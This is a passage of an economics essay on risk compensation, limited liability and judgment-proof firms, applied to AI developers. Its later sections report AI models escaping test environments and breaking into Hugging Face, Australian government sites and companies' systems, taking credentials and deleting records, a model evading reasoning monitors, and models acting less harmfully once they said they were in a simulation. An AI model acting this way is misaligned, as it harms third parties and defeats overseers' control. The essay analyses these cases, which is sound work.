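Most belt laws changed too little for researchers to detect a modest effect on pedestrians. Evans notes that American road deaths are typically 50 percent higher in July and August than in January and February, and that a single state may have only a few hundred relevant deaths a year. This makes even a 7 percent fall in occupant deaths hard to detect, and a smaller rise in pedestrian deaths would be harder to detect because pedestrians make up far fewer of the deaths.

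Pedestrians can also protect themselves by staying away from traffic. In Britain in 1935, nearly six people died on foot or on bicycles for each person who died in a car. By 2006, about one died on foot or on a bicycle for every two who died in cars. Adams attributes much of this change to people walking and cycling less, including parents who kept their children away from busy roads. If drivers become more dangerous and pedestrians stay at home, deaths may not rise, but the pedestrians are still worse off. Cohen and Einav could not check for this, because they had no state-level figures on how much people walked or cycled.

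Another test came after 1976, when about half of American states repealed laws that required motorcyclists to wear helmets. Evans found that motorcyclists' deaths rose by about 25 percent compared with states that kept their laws. Based on changes in helmet use alone, the expected rise was about 18 percent. If riders had become much more careful without helmets, the rise should have been smaller than expected. But other researchers' estimates ranged from about 7 to 40 percent, and the comparison covers only the riders' own safety.

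### When drivers pay less for the harm they cause

Researchers can use seat belt laws to test how drivers respond to being better protected. To test for moral hazard, they can use changes in liability, which alter who pays for a crash without making it less dangerous.

Starting in the 1970s, some American states adopted "no-fault" insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have a limited right to sue the driver who caused the crash. Alma Cohen, who also worked on the belt study, and Rajeev Dehejia examined the effect in 2004, using state data from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that reducing drivers' liability raised road deaths by about 6 percent.

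This result is striking because drivers still had strong reasons to be careful. They could die in a crash, lose their licence or go to prison. In the earlier example of a developer with two risks, release speed, and therefore harm to outsiders, would rise by 6 percent if the internalized share fell from 5 percent to about 4.2 percent.

The finding is not settled. In 2001, David Loughran of RAND found no clear effect of no-fault laws on fatal accidents. States also chose whether to adopt no-fault, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected road deaths. Even so, the finding is more relevant to who pays for AI harms than any result about seat belts, because a seat belt doesn't change a driver's responsibility to other people.

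### Protection that is dangerous to others

Some forms of protection endanger other people even if nobody drives differently. The occupants of a heavy pickup truck are safer in a collision with a small car, but the people in the small car are in more danger. In a 2004 study of the "arms race" on American roads, the economist Michelle White estimated that for each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people. The harm to others would then be more than four times the benefit to the owners. (People who buy large vehicles may also drive differently, which makes the effect of the vehicle itself harder to isolate.)

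Height matters as well as weight, because a tall, blunt front end strikes a pedestrian's chest or head instead of the legs. In 2023, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared nearly 18,000 pedestrian crashes and found that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45 percent more likely to kill the person they hit than vehicles with low, sloping fronts.

American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022, as buyers moved from cars to SUVs and pickups. Larger vehicles can explain only part of the increase, because most of it came after dark and people drive large vehicles in daylight too.

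The danger comes from the vehicle itself rather than from a change in the owner's driving, so this is not risk compensation. In terms of the two-risk example, a bigger vehicle lowers *r*, the owner's risk, but raises *h*, the risk to outsiders. A seat belt lowers *r* without changing *h*.

### How far drivers resemble companies

The size of the offset on the roads is a poor guide to what an AI developer would do, because a developer has more room to respond to a safeguard than a driver has to respond to a seat belt. Most drivers gain only a few minutes by going faster, and police and speed limits restrict how much faster they can go. A developer may gain a lot of revenue by releasing a model earlier, and usually faces no equivalent of a speed limit.

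Belt laws also mostly affected people who had chosen not to wear a seat belt. Someone who buckles up only to avoid a fine may not feel much safer, and so may have no reason to drive faster. AI developers choose many of their own safeguards, sometimes specifically so they can release a model, and are therefore more likely to take the added protection into account.

A country has millions of drivers, so one person's misjudgment barely affects the death toll, and researchers can compare thousands of deaths before and after a law. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and one of them could respond very differently from the average. A rare catastrophe would also provide no monthly figures in which to look for a change.

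The pedestrian test can be adapted to AI. To find out whether a safeguard that protects a developer also makes it less careful, researchers would need to count harms that the safeguard cannot directly prevent. For instance, if a company improved a filter that blocks embarrassing answers, researchers could check whether criminals then committed more fraud with its models. They would have to adjust for growth in the number of users, just as road researchers adjust for miles driven. They would also have to check whether the new model was more useful to criminals, since a more capable model, like a heavier truck, can be more dangerous to strangers even if its owner is as careful as before.

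## How much of a catastrophe's cost a developer would bear

The American no-fault laws suggest that people may take less care when they pay for less of the harm they cause. A company can end up paying for only part of the harm it causes even if the law makes it liable for all of it, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that judgment-proof people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, gives the example of people who drive both recklessly and too much, and extends the argument to companies.

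Suppose a company worth $10 million runs a chemical plant. Each year there is a 2 percent chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. A safeguard costing $500,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The safeguard would save society $1 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. But the owners can lose only the $10 million their company is worth, so the safeguard saves them just $100,000 a year on average and they turn it down.

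The owners may also keep a plant open that does more harm than good. Without the safeguard, the plant causes $2 million of expected harm a year, but the owners count only $200,000 of it, so a yearly profit of $500,000 is enough for them to keep it running.

If *p* is the probability of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, society's expected loss is *pH*. The owners' expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. Once the harm exceeds the assets, the owners bear only *A*/*H* of it, a fraction that shrinks as the harm grows.

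In 1990, Randolph Beard pointed out that the possibility of bankruptcy can also push a company to spend more on safety. If a company goes bankrupt after an accident, the money it had already spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims. The victims in effect pay for part of the company's safety measures, which makes those measures cheaper for the owners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) quotes Shavell's remark that someone with few assets could in theory even take too much care.

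When accidents are likely, a company that couldn't pay for all the harm may still be willing to spend more on a safeguard than it is worth to society. For example, a company might have $80 million and a 40 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident, which a safeguard would cut to 39 percent. The safeguard is worth $1 million to society, but the owners would pay up to $1.31 million for it, because there is a 39 percent chance that the money would otherwise go to victims. If the safeguard instead cut the chance from 2 to 1 percent, the owners would pay no more than $810,000.

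As Trout notes, the effect also applies only to spending that makes an accident less likely, not to spending that makes it less severe. Beard's subsidy is negligible for a rare catastrophe that would do far more damage than the company could pay for.

### A disaster that kills 10 million people

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. In a hypothetical case, a developer of this size has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. Both numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any company's risk. At $14 million a life, a round figure close to those US agencies use to evaluate safety rules, the loss from the disaster would be $140 trillion.

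Limited liability caps the shareholders' loss from the disaster at $1.75 trillion, or 1.25 percent of the loss to society. The table shows what three safeguards would be worth.

| Safeguard | Worth to the owners | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability, to 0.5 percent | $8.75 billion | $700 billion |
| Halve the number of deaths, to 5 million | Nothing | $700 billion |
| Cut the number of deaths to 125,000 | Nothing | $1.38 trillion |

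Halving the probability of a catastrophe and halving its death toll save the same number of lives on average. But if 5 million people die instead of 10 million, the company still goes bankrupt, so its owners gain nothing. A safeguard that limits deaths has financial value to them only if it brings the toll below 125,000, the point at which damages equal the company's value. That would require preventing almost 99 percent of the deaths.

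A company that cared only about its share price would still have good reason to make the disaster less likely, because $8.75 billion pays for a great deal of testing. The fact that the company would bear only a small share of the disaster's cost matters most for precautions that cost more than that. If waiting several months to release a model would halve the risk but cost the company $10 billion in profit, the owners would lose by waiting, although society would gain 70 times as much as they lost.

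A safeguard that only makes the disaster less deadly would give the owners no reason to speed up, but one that makes it less likely would, because it protects them too. Suppose each doubling of release speed is worth the same amount to the developer, as in the two-risk example, and this disaster accounts for half of everything the developer counts as a cost of speed. If a safeguard halves the disaster's probability at any given speed, the developer will go a third faster, which offsets a third of the safety gain.

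The figure of 1.25 percent is an upper limit, since a court might blame the criminals who misused the model rather than the developer, and the company might survive. Victims would also probably collect much less than the owners lost, because most of a technology company's market value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster could destroy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it applied to sell its shares. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of $140 trillion. Mowshowitz also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so suppliers might compete with victims for whatever remained.

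### Smaller disasters and smaller developers

The same company could pay for most lesser disasters in full. The next table compares it with a developer worth $200 million, showing the largest share of the loss that could fall on each company's owners if courts held the company liable for all of it.

| Deaths | Loss at $14 million a life | Developer worth $1.75 trillion | Developer worth $200 million |
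|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $140 million | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | $14 billion | 100% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | $1.4 trillion | 100% | 0.014% |
| 10 million | $140 trillion | 1.25% | 0.00014% |

The small developer has about as little at stake in a disaster that kills 1,000 people as the large one has in a disaster that kills 10 million. If the small developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers needed to run the model), it also can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. It could therefore do far more harm than it could pay for.

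In 2025, Trout asked which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought the claim would probably bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, and perhaps Anthropic, which Trout valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic's cash alone later grew to more than six times the claim. Whether a developer is judgment-proof for a given disaster can therefore change within a year or so, and a fall in share prices could reverse the change just as quickly.

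### Harms that nobody sues over

Even a developer that could pay for all the harm might not have to, because many victims may never make a claim. Suppose scammers use an AI model to take $50 each from 100 million people. A company worth $1.75 trillion could easily pay the $5 billion total, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $50. Many victims would not know that the scammers used AI, let alone which model. A court might also put most of the blame on others, such as the scammers or the platform that carried the messages.

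If one victim in ten makes a claim, a quarter of those can identify the model, and courts hold the developer responsible for a fifth of each loss, the developer pays $25 million. These fractions are also illustrative. The developer's internalized share is half of 1 percent, which is lower than in the disaster that kills 10 million people, even though the company is in no danger of bankruptcy. A class action, which combines many small claims in one lawsuit, would let more victims claim, but it would not help them identify the model or increase the developer's share of the blame.

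Toxic waste creates similar problems. Superfund, the American law on contaminated sites, makes polluters pay for cleaning them up. Each claim names nearly a dozen parties on average (Akey and Appel 2020, *The Limits of Limited Liability*). They may include previous owners of the site, other companies that polluted it and the firms that transported the waste. The government has a fund for cases in which the polluter is bankrupt or unknown.

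Some harms appear so slowly that the company may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that small firms, which have few assets for victims to claim, had become more common in dangerous American industries during the 1970s, as courts began to enforce liability for slow hazards such as workplace carcinogens. Boomhower warns that such comparisons between industries can reflect other differences between them.

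People who suffer other diffuse harms have no legal claim. For example, a translator who loses work because clients switch to AI generally cannot sue the developer.

### Reputation, insurance and conscience

The calculation for the large disaster includes only what shareholders could lose on their shares. Several other factors could make a developer more or less careful.

Reputation matters most when the courts would not hold the developer responsible, because customers might leave after a disaster, or a government might ban the model, even if no victim could win a lawsuit. But a ruined reputation cannot raise the shareholders' loss on the company above $1.75 trillion, because that is all they have in it. They might also lose money on other investments. For example, a pension fund that owned shares in banks, airlines and other AI companies would suffer if a disaster damaged the whole economy.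 Trout compares the possible effect on the AI industry to that of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which people lost trust in nuclear companies that had nothing to do with it. A developer that looks only at its own share price ignores its shareholders' losses on other investments.

Insurance would cover very little of the cost. Trout treats $20 billion as the limit of commercial cover, which is one seven-thousandth of the loss in the example. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one claim. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI. A developer has little reason to buy more cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that victims would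 otherwise bear.

A developer important enough to hope for a government rescue could be less careful, because its shareholders might keep part of their investment after a disaster. Even a government could not pay for the very worst disasters. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because after an existential disaster there may be nobody left to compensate anyone.

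Fear for their own lives would have little effect on the company's executives unless the disaster was much larger. If it killed 10 million people at random from the world's population, each executive would have about a 1 in 800 chance of dying. At the same $14 million a life, halving a 1 percent risk of that disaster would be worth less than $100 to each executive. Self-preservation would matter much more if the disaster would kill everyone, except to executives who expected a rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

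Conscience could matter more. Suppose the managers would give up $175,000 of the company's money to save a stranger's life. That is a small part of $14 million, but over 10 million deaths it comes to $1.75 trillion, as much as the shareholders could lose. It would also give the managers a reason to reduce the number of deaths, which liability does not. Halving the death toll would be worth $8.75 billion to them instead of nothing.

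How much conscience affects a developer's decisions depends on who controls the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, so their personal values may matter more than those of managers whom ordinary shareholders could dismiss. But Mowshowitz also reads the company's filing to mean that it will not slow down its most advanced work unless the whole industry does.

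### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

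The length of that section is a poor measure of how seriously Anthropic takes the risk of a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought that Anthropic had played down the danger. Companies list risks partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding those risks. These disclosures do not set money aside for victims or give them any new right to sue.

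A company's accounts are unlikely to show the cost either. Akey and Appel describe American accounting rules from the 1990s that required a company to record a liability for environmental cleanup if a loss was probable and it could reasonably estimate the amount. In their sample of listed companies, 30 percent reported in their 1997 accounts that they had recorded such a liability. A 1 percent chance of a disaster of unknown size would fail both parts of that test. Investors could read about it in the company's list of risks, but it would not reduce the company's reported profits or assets.

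### Texas oil producers before and after compulsory bonds

If Shavell was right, companies should become more careful when they lose some of their protection from liability. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower used a change in Texas law to test this on thousands of oil and gas producers.

About four-fifths of these producers had revenue of less than roughly $1 million a year, while a well blowout, in which the driller loses control of the pressure, could cost tens of millions. When a well stops producing, the owner is supposed to plug it with cement to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. Owners who went bankrupt left "orphan" wells for the state to plug. In 2001 and 2002, Texas collected only about $1.7 million of the $5.2 million in penalties it had imposed for violations of oil and gas rules, mostly because the companies had gone out of business with no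 assets.

In June 2001, the Texas legislature voted to require a bond from every producer. Almost all of them bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the producer failed to clean up. Before then, most producers had avoided a bond by paying a $100 "Good Guy Fee", which was open to anyone who had followed the rules for four years. Under the new requirement, a producer with up to ten wells could post a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond amount per year, but sometimes charged more than 15 percent if a producer was financially weak or had a bad safety record. A $25,000 bond might therefore cost $500 a year for a producer the insurer trusted, and $3,750 or more for one it considered risky.

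The rule took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, and companies could not change it. Boomhower could therefore compare similar producers in the same month, when only some of them already needed a bond.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent. Small producers accounted for the increase. Among the smallest fifth, 28 percent left in the year after the requirement took effect, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7 percent left in each year. Small producers that stayed in business cut their output by about 5 percent.

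Environmental results also improved.

| Outcome | All producers | Smallest 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among producers leaving the industry | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | −25% | −33% |

(A lease is a piece of land where a producer has the right to drill.) Companies leaving the industry orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

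The departure of bad operators explains only part of the improvement. In the 2015 version of the study, the producers that left had committed 42 percent more violations per well than those that stayed, but violations also fell among those that stayed, by nearly as much as in the industry as a whole. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that large drillers' violations hardly changed. These drillers could already pay for the damage they were likely to do, so the bond added little to what they had at stake.

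The evidence is stronger for companies' decisions to leave than for the environmental improvements. To study rarer events, such as blowouts, Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and other things might have changed over that time. Blowouts also fell sharply around the time of the vote in June 2001, nine months before anyone had to comply. Producers may have been trying to earn lower premiums, but the timing could also be a coincidence. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in those two years and found them mostly procedural and unlikely to explain the fall.

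### Parent companies and toxic waste

Akey and Appel studied the reverse change, in which companies gained protection from liability. A large corporation often owns its factories through subsidiaries. These are legally separate companies, so if one can't pay for a cleanup, the parent usually doesn't have to.

The Superfund law made an exception for a parent that "operated" the polluted site, but did not define the term. In some parts of the United States, federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so, while in others a parent was liable only in unusual cases, such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling protected parents more in about half of the country and changed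 little in the rest.

The data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 factories each. Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the factories whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

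The factories appear to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. Their output and employment did not change measurably, but they became 15 to 17 percent less likely to modify their equipment or production processes to reduce pollution. Such changes were already uncommon, so this was a fall of less than one percentage point. An AI company might likewise cut back on testing or security without changing its release date.

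The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, as the theory predicts, because a parent gains from the ruling only if its subsidiary cannot pay. The effect was also stronger where executives' pay rewarded them more for volatile share prices, since these executives benefit if a gamble succeeds and lose less if it fails.

One weakness is that the factories reported their own emissions, though government audits have found the figures fairly accurate. The government may also have put less effort into pursuing weak subsidiaries once it could no longer hold their parent companies liable, so some of the extra pollution might have been a response to less enforcement rather than to the parents' new protection.

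### From oil wells to AI developers

In both studies, companies did more harm when they could leave others to pay for it. Neither study included a company worth over a trillion dollars, but a large company can still be judgment-proof. A driller with $250,000 that risks a $20 million blowout could pay at most 1.25 percent of the damage, the same share as the AI developer in the example. Some large industrial companies have also been unable to pay for their pollution. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

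The large Texas drillers are the best comparison for a large AI developer facing disasters it could pay for. Their exits and violations barely changed when bonds became compulsory. The small drillers are a better guide to how a small developer might behave, or a large one facing a possible loss far greater than its value.

Public attention does not seem to be enough to prevent the problem. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose more at factories with publicly traded parents, although investors and journalists can examine those companies more easily than private ones. However, the leading AI developers receive far more attention than a typical chemical manufacturer, and a serious accident could bring strict new laws within months. The increase in pollution also came mainly from factories whose parents were short of money or already had environmental debts. A developer with $131 billion in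 cash has less reason to cut safety spending to pay its bills.

A rich company can also pass its risks to a poor one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied sales of oil and gas wells in four American states between 1992 and 2023 in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than those that had not, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells sold to small companies were especially unlikely to be plugged. Some of these buyers may have hoped to restart production, but others could walk away and leave the public with the cleanup. An AI developer might similarly leave the riskiest uses of its model to a subsidiary or a small business customer with few assets, though it would benefit only if courts held the smaller company alone responsible.

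The size of the drillers' response is harder to apply to AI developers, because a driller that skipped plugging a well was avoiding a nearly certain bill, while the AI disaster in the example has a 1 percent chance. Managers who think it will never happen may give it little thought whether or not they would be liable. Trout expects inability to pay to distort the largest developers' decisions less than overconfidence, competition for customers and the difficulty of keeping rivals from benefiting from their safety research.

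## What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026 and who was harmed

Nobody has a test of AI developers comparable to Boomhower's study of the Texas bonding rule. The evidence comes mostly from what the companies publish about their own decisions, along with press reports and some government documents.

A convincing case of risk compensation would need a safeguard, a release that the safeguard made faster, and a record of who bore the remaining harm. A fast release isn't enough evidence by itself, because a developer that ignored harm to outsiders would release just as fast without the safeguard. A delay doesn't rule out risk compensation either, because the developer may be waiting for a safeguard that will let it release something more dangerous.

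### Safeguards as a condition of release

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that tie releases to safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the level at which its policy required them. The protections took effect on the day of the release, so the requirement didn't visibly delay it. OpenAI announced similar preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology in its rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework.

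The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A model reaches "Critical", the level above High in OpenAI's framework, in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

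By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered good enough for release. Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

Whether the safeguards made this release faster depends on the comparison. Suppose OpenAI would have released Astra on 15 August without the framework, and in December with the framework but without the new safeguards. (Both dates are invented, and OpenAI has published neither.) Then the framework delayed the release by 19 days, and the safeguards brought it forward by about three months. Risk compensation concerns the second comparison. If OpenAI meant what its framework said, it would not have released Astra in September without the new safeguards, so they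 made the release faster.

OpenAI is in a similar position to the developer in the earlier example that promised to keep outsiders' expected harm below a fixed limit. But OpenAI's limit is a judgement about severe harm rather than a number, so outsiders can't check whether the risk stayed the same.

One of OpenAI's tests gives a rough idea of how large the offset would have to be. The company tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. This gain would disappear if criminals made nearly five times as many attempts, or if each successful request did nearly five times as much harm because Astra is more capable. The test measures only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses separate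 software to screen requests.

OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this safeguard also became less reliable. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

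Both companies also restrict who can use their most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company lets selected partners use Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers get models such as Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards in place. So safeguards seem to affect how widely a company releases a capability, as well as when. A developer that gave full weight to outsiders' losses would also release a safer model more widely, so we can't tell from this pattern how much weight either company gives those losses.

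### Whom Astra's safeguards protected

Most of Astra's safeguards protect both OpenAI and outsiders, but not equally.

| Safeguard | Benefit to OpenAI | Benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or blocking help with cyberattacks | Less blame after an attack | Fewer attacks |
| Encrypting the model and isolating it during tests | Less risk of theft | Fewer attacks with a stolen copy, fewer break-ins by the model |
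| Monitoring the model for unauthorized actions | Fewer accidents that anger customers | Fewer break-ins by the model |
| Limiting access to advanced cyber capabilities | Less blame after an attack | Fewer people able to attack them |

The first and last safeguards mainly protect outsiders, but they have drawbacks for OpenAI and its users. OpenAI warned users that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, sometimes including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and monitoring takes a lot of computing power. A company that ignored harm to strangers would have little reason to accept these drawbacks. OpenAI evidently counts some of that harm, whether from concern for the victims or from fear of losing customers or facing new laws, so it has a reason to go faster when a safeguard reduces the harm.

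### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The best-documented harm to outsiders in 2026 came from unreleased models that AI companies were still training or testing. In July, several OpenAI models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner.

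After that incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and test runs and found that its models had also entered Australian government websites in June. In the most serious case, someone had asked an internal agent how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, couldn't find the figure, so it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes what the models did at each agency.

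| Agency | What OpenAI's models did | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Ran commands, took internal files and login credentials, left files behind | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed key to download survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials found in a public crime map to retrieve settings and logs | 18 September |
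| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to get around access controls, but apparently downloaded only public data | 24 September |

OpenAI said its models had not taken records about individual patients or crimes. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The known victims were therefore the agencies, whose staff had to investigate the breach and secure their systems.

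OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first noticed it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, so the government caused some of the delay. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which conflicts with Stanciuc's later account.

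OpenAI bore a substantial part of the cost. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing data on its agents' attacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). OpenAI also promised a taskforce of local experts and credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund for Australian governments and businesses. Australian taxpayers paid for government agencies' own work, at least at first.

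Because of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. A delay caused by the Australian breaches is harder to find. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach when it released Astra on 3 September, but the Australian government did not.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the breaches and its response to them. The next day, OpenAI (2026) added to Astra's safety report an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. The taskforce on reporting such incidents was not due to make its proposals until later in the year. However, Astra had protections that the Medicare agent lacked, so the dots launch doesn't show that OpenAI ignored what had happened.

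These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI gave the Medicare agent more freedom because a new safeguard had made it safer, so carelessness is a better explanation for the breach than risk compensation.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The Hugging Face disclosure also led Anthropic to review records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026), and later found a fourth. In each test, the model was supposed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that Anthropic could measure their full abilities.

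| Model | Who was affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with a similar name to the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems, one of them at a security company | Published malicious software that ran on these systems, then used the security company's credentials to enter its database |
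| Internal research model | A company found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke in, then stopped when it realized the target was real |

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organizations on 27 July, much faster than OpenAI notified Australia. The two organizations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic helped them repair the damage, but its July report does not mention paying them compensation.

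These incidents come closer to risk compensation than the Medicare breach does. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. The environment was not sealed, and third parties suffered the consequences. Confidence in this safeguard may have made it seem acceptable to run a model without other safeguards or to monitor it less closely. Viscusi suspected something similar of parents who trusted child-resistant medicine caps.

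The testers may not have been more careful without a seal, though. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

Anthropic's earlier security work had concentrated on its own systems. Starting in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It also cut the number of accounts with access to customer data or its model files. Anthropic says it overlooked tests in this effort, especially those run by other organizations. A developer that cares more about its own losses than about harm to others would make the same choice, as in the two-risk example. But the choice may have had other reasons, since thieves could also use a stolen model to harm outsiders, and a test with a fictional target had looked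 harmless.

Anthropic slowed some of its work. In April, before it knew about any of the break-ins, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix flaws that rewarded cheating. It stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and paused riskier training for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. These pauses were probably expensive, but Anthropic did not say whether they delayed the release of any model.

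Anthropic also tested whether its newer models were safer. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If real-world rates match those in the simulation, the newer models would take as many severely harmful actions as Mythos 5 if Anthropic put them in similar situations 2.7 times as often. Anthropic warned that the results might not carry over to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation.

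### Criminals who use AI

The victims of those incidents could learn which company's model had broken in, but ordinary cybercrime is much harder to trace to a developer. In August 2026, a week before releasing Astra, OpenAI joined Anthropic and more than 100 other companies in signing an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

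In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers were using cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to other models. OpenAI released Astra in September, but neither safeguards on Astra nor a later release could have stopped attackers who relied on open models. If attackers bought resold access to a leading developer's model, that developer's safeguards and release date would matter more. Without a count of attacks by model, nobody can say how much of the rise to attribute to each company.

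The Centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Potential victims pay for most of that practice. A hospital that avoids an attack by spending more on security has still lost money because of the danger, just as the British pedestrians who stayed away from busy roads were still affected by the traffic. AI can also help hospitals find and fix flaws, so a full account of the harm would subtract that benefit.

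### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

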